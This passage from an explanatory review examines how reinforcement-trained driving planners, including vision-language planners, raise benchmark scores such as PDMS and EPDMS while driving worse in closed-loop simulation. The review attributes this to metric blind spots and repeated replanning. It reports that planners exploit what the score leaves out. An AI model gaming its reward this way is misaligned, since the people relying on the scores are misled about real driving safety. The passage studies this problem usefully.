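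This is weak evidence of worse driving. The average peak jerk after training was still about 1 m/s³, a quarter of nuPlan's bound, and passengers might not notice the difference. Plan-R1's planned paths also became steadier, and it left the road less often.

### What the controller smooths away

The third blind spot concerns the controller and vehicle model. Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans by replacing each position, except the endpoints, with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

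$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_{i-1} + p_i + p_{i+1}}{3}$$

On two sets of difficult scenes, this removed 70 and 74 per cent of the heading jitter and changed mean PDMS by −0.003 and +0.007. Both PDMS changes could be due to chance. In one illustrative scene, a visibly wavy plan from v2 scored 0.979, while the human's path scored 0.878.

Qwen-Drive's plans have smooth paths but uneven speeds. After reinforcement learning, its planned acceleration peaked at 1.65 m/s² on average, but the simulated car reached only 0.28 m/s². Evening out the planned speeds along the same path almost halved the largest speed change and lowered PDMS by 0.0002.

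Whether this insensitivity is a fault depends on the car. If a real vehicle has a similar controller, passengers never feel the wobble, and Zhu and colleagues accept that the benchmark has not failed when a planner and controller work well together. Problems arise if another controller follows the plans more closely, or if successive plans disagree.

In NAVSIM v2's two-stage test, extended comfort measures such disagreement by comparing two successive plans. The table shows the first-stage extended comfort result and the combined score of both stages.

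| Planner | Extended comfort | Two-stage EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.76 → 0.33 | 0.278 → 0.270 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.77 → 0.20 | 0.263 → 0.255 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.81 → 0.34 | 0.303 → 0.306 |
| NoRD | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.178 → 0.257 |

Only NoRD's total score changed by more than chance could explain. After reinforcement learning, the other three planners stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but lower extended comfort scores offset much of this improvement. When Zhu and colleagues rescored existing plans using EPDMS without extended comfort, these three planners gained 0.06 to 0.08 on the original scenes. In the official first stage, which uses the same scenes, their gains were zero or slightly negative.

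Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to the planners having to replan from rendered images. Drops in the extended comfort score may explain more of it. Extended comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16, so drops of 0.44 to 0.56 can lower EPDMS by up to 0.05 to 0.07, which is most of the loss.

### Opposite results from the same training

Zhu and colleagues let the planners drive in simulation through 288 failure-prone scenes from *World Engine* (2026), which reconstructs recorded drives in three dimensions so that a simulator can render them from new positions. Each drive lasted four seconds. The planner made a new plan every half-second, while the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. In one condition, an LQR controller and a bicycle model carried out the plans. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at its planned position and gave it the planned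 speed. The first plan in each scene was identical in both conditions.

| Planner | PDMS with controller | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
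| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

With the controller, optimisation helped all five planners. With playback, reinforcement learning made both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive much worse. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 with playback, but fell from 66 to 27 with the controller.

The reversal came from repeated planning rather than from roughness within a single plan. When Zhu and colleagues made the reinforcement-trained Qwen-Drive follow its first plan for all four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only −0.005.

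To see how, take the moment when a new plan replaces an old one. Let $a$ be the car's speed at that moment, $b$ the speed that the old plan had set for half a second later, and $c$ the speed that the new plan sets for that same later time. Under playback, the car's speed over that half-second changes by

$$c - a = \underbrace{(b - a)}_{\text{old plan's change}} + \underbrace{(c - b)}_{\text{revision}}$$

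Suppose a plan sets a speed of 8 m/s after half a second and 7 m/s after a full second. The car reaches 8 m/s and plans again. The new plan sets 10 m/s for the moment when the old plan had set 7 m/s. The old plan would have slowed the car by 1 m/s, but the revision adds 3 m/s, so the car speeds up by 2 m/s.

Qwen-Drive did this persistently. After reinforcement learning, 83 per cent of its plans in an earlier set of 287 playback drives slowed down between the first and second half-second. But in 196 of those drives, every new plan revised the speed upwards. The imitation version did so in one drive. In one example, the version trained with reinforcement learning accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction, while the imitation version stopped and then drove on safely.

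ReCogDrive failed differently. Some of its playback plans moved the car forward for half a second and then back by more than half a metre. After reinforcement learning, the number of such plans rose from 13 to 528 out of 2,288 for the smaller version, and from 1 to 646 for the larger.

Playback is unrealistic because no real car can jump to a planned position. The controller condition matches the one that produced the training reward, so gains should be easiest to find there. A real car's steering, brakes and delays differ from those in both conditions. The experiment shows that the gains depend on how the car carries out its plans, but not whether they would grow or shrink on a real road.

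### NoRD and what remains unexplained

NoRD, a vision-language planner, was trained on PDMS and still improved on most of the measures that PDMS does not include. It improved under both the controller and playback. Of the four reinforcement-trained planners in the two-stage test, only NoRD showed a clear gain.

One reason may be that it started badly. Its PDMS before reinforcement learning was 0.738, and even afterwards it scored lower than the imitation versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive. A planner that often leaves the road can gain a lot by learning to stay on it. NoRD's average progress score, for example, is the share of plans that pass the gates times the progress of those that pass. Before and after training, this product was

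$$0.817 \times 0.846 = 0.691, \qquad 0.923 \times 0.847 = 0.782$$

NoRD therefore gained 0.09 in progress without driving any further in the scenes it passed. Its plans became slightly slower on average.

Another possible reason is that NoRD picks from a fixed vocabulary of trajectories derived from human driving, so the reward can change which trajectory it picks but not the shape of any trajectory. Zhu and colleagues mention both this explanation and TOAD's penalties for leaving the original plan, but they tested neither. Testing the vocabulary explanation would require a version of NoRD without the vocabulary, trained in the same way.

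Qwen-Drive had the largest reversal, even though its reward included closeness to the human path and its random variations during training were smooth curves. Its heading jitter barely rose, and the simulated car followed its plans more closely after training than before. Smooth planned paths evidently do not prevent a reversal, which makes a simple explanation harder. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that training selected motions because the controller would hide them.

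Rendered images do not seem to be the cause either. Replacing recorded images with rendered ones lowered the scores of both Qwen-Drive versions by similar amounts, 0.079 and 0.071. But that check used only the original positions, and rendered images may be worse where the car has strayed from them. The closed-loop results for these five planners also come from one released copy of each version, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

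### Rewarding the motion instead of the plan

If repeated planning causes the damage, the reward could account for it. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond the Benchmark* while adapting a released diffusion planner, SimWAM, to a new car and city with data from 51 minutes of ordinary driving. They trained it first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with one of several rewards, all based on EPDMS plus rules for stop signs, crosswalks and people directing traffic.

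The trajectory reward scores a whole four-second plan, as most NAVSIM training does. The alternative scores the motion that results when the car follows only the start of each plan and then plans again. The planner receives the speed and position that its own plans produced, but the camera images stay as recorded, on the assumption that the car will not move far from the human's position in a few seconds. The reward is

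$$R = R_{\text{exec}}\,\big(0.5 + 0.5\,R_{\text{hum}}\big)$$

where $R_{\text{exec}}$ is the score of the executed motion. $R_{\text{hum}}$ is 1 if the speed change at the start of the plan is close to the range seen in human driving, falls to 0 further away, and is always 0 if that segment is unsafe.

The test used 90 four-second events, half of which the released planner had failed in open loop. A video model generated new camera images as the car drove. The human driver's recorded path succeeded in all 90 events, which suggests that the simulation itself did not cause failures.

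| Training | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Imitation on new data | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then trajectory reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then reward with generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then reward on executed motion | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

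The trajectory reward produced the best open-loop score but the worst driving. Most of its open-loop gain came from a comfort term, which rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Rewarding the executed motion instead raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, or about 15 of the 90 events. The success rate was still 94.4 per cent without the human speed term, so nearly all of the improvement came from rewarding the executed motion. Generating new video during training did not help further, and it increased the time for each simulated drive from 0.9 to 17 seconds.

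*Beyond the Benchmark* traces the failure to a small speed error. On fixed images, the first segment of the released planner's plans was 0.18 m/s faster than the car's current speed. The difference was 0.64 m/s after imitation and 0.70 m/s after training on the trajectory reward. The planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so an uncorrected error of 0.7 m/s would add about 5 m/s in four seconds. The trajectory reward hardly responds to such errors. Making the first segment of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster changed their score by less than 0.001 on average. After training on executed motion, the first segment of the planner's plans was 0.07 m/s slower than the car's current speed.

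This explains why the trajectory reward did not correct the fault, but it does not fully explain the drop in success. Imitation introduced most of the speed error, yet success rose at that stage from 82.2 to 84.4 per cent. Success then fell by 6 points under the trajectory reward, although the speed error grew by only 0.06 m/s. Some other change in the planner must have contributed to the drop, unless success is very sensitive to that increase.

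The result also depends on the data. When the same team repeated the training on NAVSIM and tested 180 events, the success rate was 88.3 per cent after imitation, 89.6 with the trajectory reward and 90.9 with the reward on executed motion. There the trajectory reward did not lower the success rate, and the reward on executed motion beat it by only two or three events. All four researchers also worked on *When the Score Becomes the Target*, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

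### Practising on reconstructed failures

In *World Engine*, a different team trained a planner by imitation, found 5,340 training scenes in which its plans failed, and used them for reinforcement learning. Like PDMS, their reward covers collisions, the road edge, progress, time to collision and comfort. The experiments varied the driving that this reward scored. The table shows results on 288 rare test scenes, with all figures out of 100.

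| Extra training | Open-loop PDMS | Closed-loop success | Progress | Closed-loop PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 59.2 | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Replayed synthetic variants | 62.7 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| The planner's own simulated drives | 61.9 | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Its own drives, with generated traffic | 59.8 | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

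Training on recordings raised the open-loop score by 12 points but did not change closed-loop success. Training with generated traffic, in which a diffusion model moves the other road users, gave the best closed-loop result but a lower open-loop score than two of the alternatives. Anyone choosing among these versions by open-loop PDMS would have picked the one trained on synthetic replays, which drove the shortest distance.

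If failed scenes count as zero progress, as in NAVSIM, the original planner's average progress in the scenes it passed was $46.7/0.737 = 63$, compared with 37 for the version trained on synthetic replays and 54 for the full method. Some of the added safety therefore came from more cautious driving, though much less with the full method.

*World Engine* describes moving the simulated car with an LQR controller and a bicycle model, but Zhu and colleagues found that its released code uses playback. Given the reversals in the same scenes, the ranking here might also change if the controller were used.

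The researchers also applied the approach to Huawei's driving system, whose planner had already learned from 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation on the car's own hardware, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5 per cent over 643 test cases, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8 per cent in rare interactions. In about 11,000 ordinary cases, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 per cent, so the training on rare events did not make everyday driving worse.

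In a later road test of about 200 kilometres in Shanghai, the retrained planner needed no intervention and the original needed one. That difference alone is almost no evidence of improvement, because a planner that averages one intervention per 200 kilometres would drive that far without any about 37 per cent of the time. The simulated results are much stronger evidence, and suggest that optimising a hand-built reward can improve a production planner if the planner trains in scenes that respond to its actions.

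### Broader scores

EPDMS adds terms for direction, lane keeping and consistency between plans, and some of the gains in PDMS are smaller under it. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with EPDMS, ReCogDrive-2B's gain fell from 0.042 to 0.019. DiffusionDrive v2's lead over v1 shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, which could be due to chance. On the new city's roads in *Beyond the Benchmark*, v2's EPDMS was 0.646, the lowest of 14 learned planners, and v1's was 0.748. Much of the difference comes from extended comfort, where v2 scored 0.23 and v1 scored 0.88.

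These results come from planners trained on a narrower score. A planner trained on EPDMS will tend to exploit whatever EPDMS leaves out. The trajectory reward that made SimWAM crash more often was broader than EPDMS. The terms EPDMS adds to PDMS also do little to separate similar candidates. DiffusionDrive v2's candidates tied for the best EPDMS in 269 scenes, compared with 274 for PDMS.

A broader score also doesn't necessarily predict closed-loop driving better. Wang and colleagues list a published EPDMS and a Bench2Drive Driving Score for five planners, and the rank correlation is only 0.4. SafeDrive, which drives cautiously, has the second-highest EPDMS and the lowest Driving Score. Five planners are far too few to judge the metric, but there is no evidence in these results that the added terms have solved the problem.

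### Continuous sub-scores

Replacing pass-or-fail tests with sliding scales would remove some of the flat regions. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous versions of the comfort score on existing plans. The strictest was

$$C = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \max_k r_k\right)$$

where $r_k$ is the largest value of comfort quantity $k$ divided by its bound. A plan that reaches a third of one bound and less of the others scores 0.67 instead of 1.

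DiffusionDrive v2 still scored higher than v1 with all three versions of the comfort formula, on both sets of difficult scenes. With the strictest version, it kept 65 per cent of its lead on one set and 75 per cent on the other. With the mildest, it kept almost all of its lead. Comfort has a weight of only 2 in 12, and the new formulas still measure the motion after the controller has smoothed it.

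A sliding scale also brings back a fault of smooth comfort penalties by rewarding a planner for driving more gently than anyone needs. With the strictest version, the human drivers' PDMS fell from 0.899 to 0.846 on NAVSIM v2's difficult scenes. Nobody in this study trained a planner on the continuous scores, so their effect as a training objective is unknown.

### Retesting in closed loop

Closed-loop tests catch failures that neither change to the formula addresses. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes planners that score well in open loop but fail to transfer. As with PDM-Open, one cause is reliance on the human driver's recorded motion. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared DrivoR with two planners that use no cameras. In 14 reconstructed NAVSIM scenes, DrivoR's lead over them grew substantially when the planners drove, even though the test covered the same short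 time. After the first step, the planners could no longer copy the recorded speed.

A closed-loop test can also be too easy. In the HUGSIM simulator, one of the planners without cameras scored 32.2 per cent and DrivoR scored 36.4 per cent, although the drives lasted up to 56 seconds. *Driving on Memory* attributes the narrow gap to how little the planner has to interact with moving traffic there.

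Closed-loop tests are not always conclusive either. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners (2026)* used predictions of open-loop quality to guide two planners and then tested them in closed loop. On 280 dangerous scenarios, ReCogDrive's success rate rose from 29.4 to 31.1 per cent, a difference of about five scenarios. In a second simulator, the other planner made more progress and left the road less often but collided slightly more. Whether that is better driving depends on how heavily collisions should be weighted, and designing the original score required the same choice of weights.

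A retest is independent only if its conditions differ from those used in training. A planner may adapt to its controller as well as to its simulator, as ReCogDrive's results under playback suggest. Zhu and colleagues recommend changing how the car carries out its plans and checking whether the score gain remains. They also recommend reporting the continuous measurements behind each sub-score, so that readers can see a rise in jerk or wobble even when the total score improves.

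A check that needs no video generation may be enough to find the worst cases early. *Beyond the Benchmark* compared the released SimWAM with two versions trained on trajectory rewards, and tested which score predicted the better planner in events where one succeeded and the other failed. The score of a single plan was right in 43 and 49 per cent of those events in the two comparisons, no better than chance. The score of the executed motion, computed on recorded images, was right in 73 and 69 per cent.
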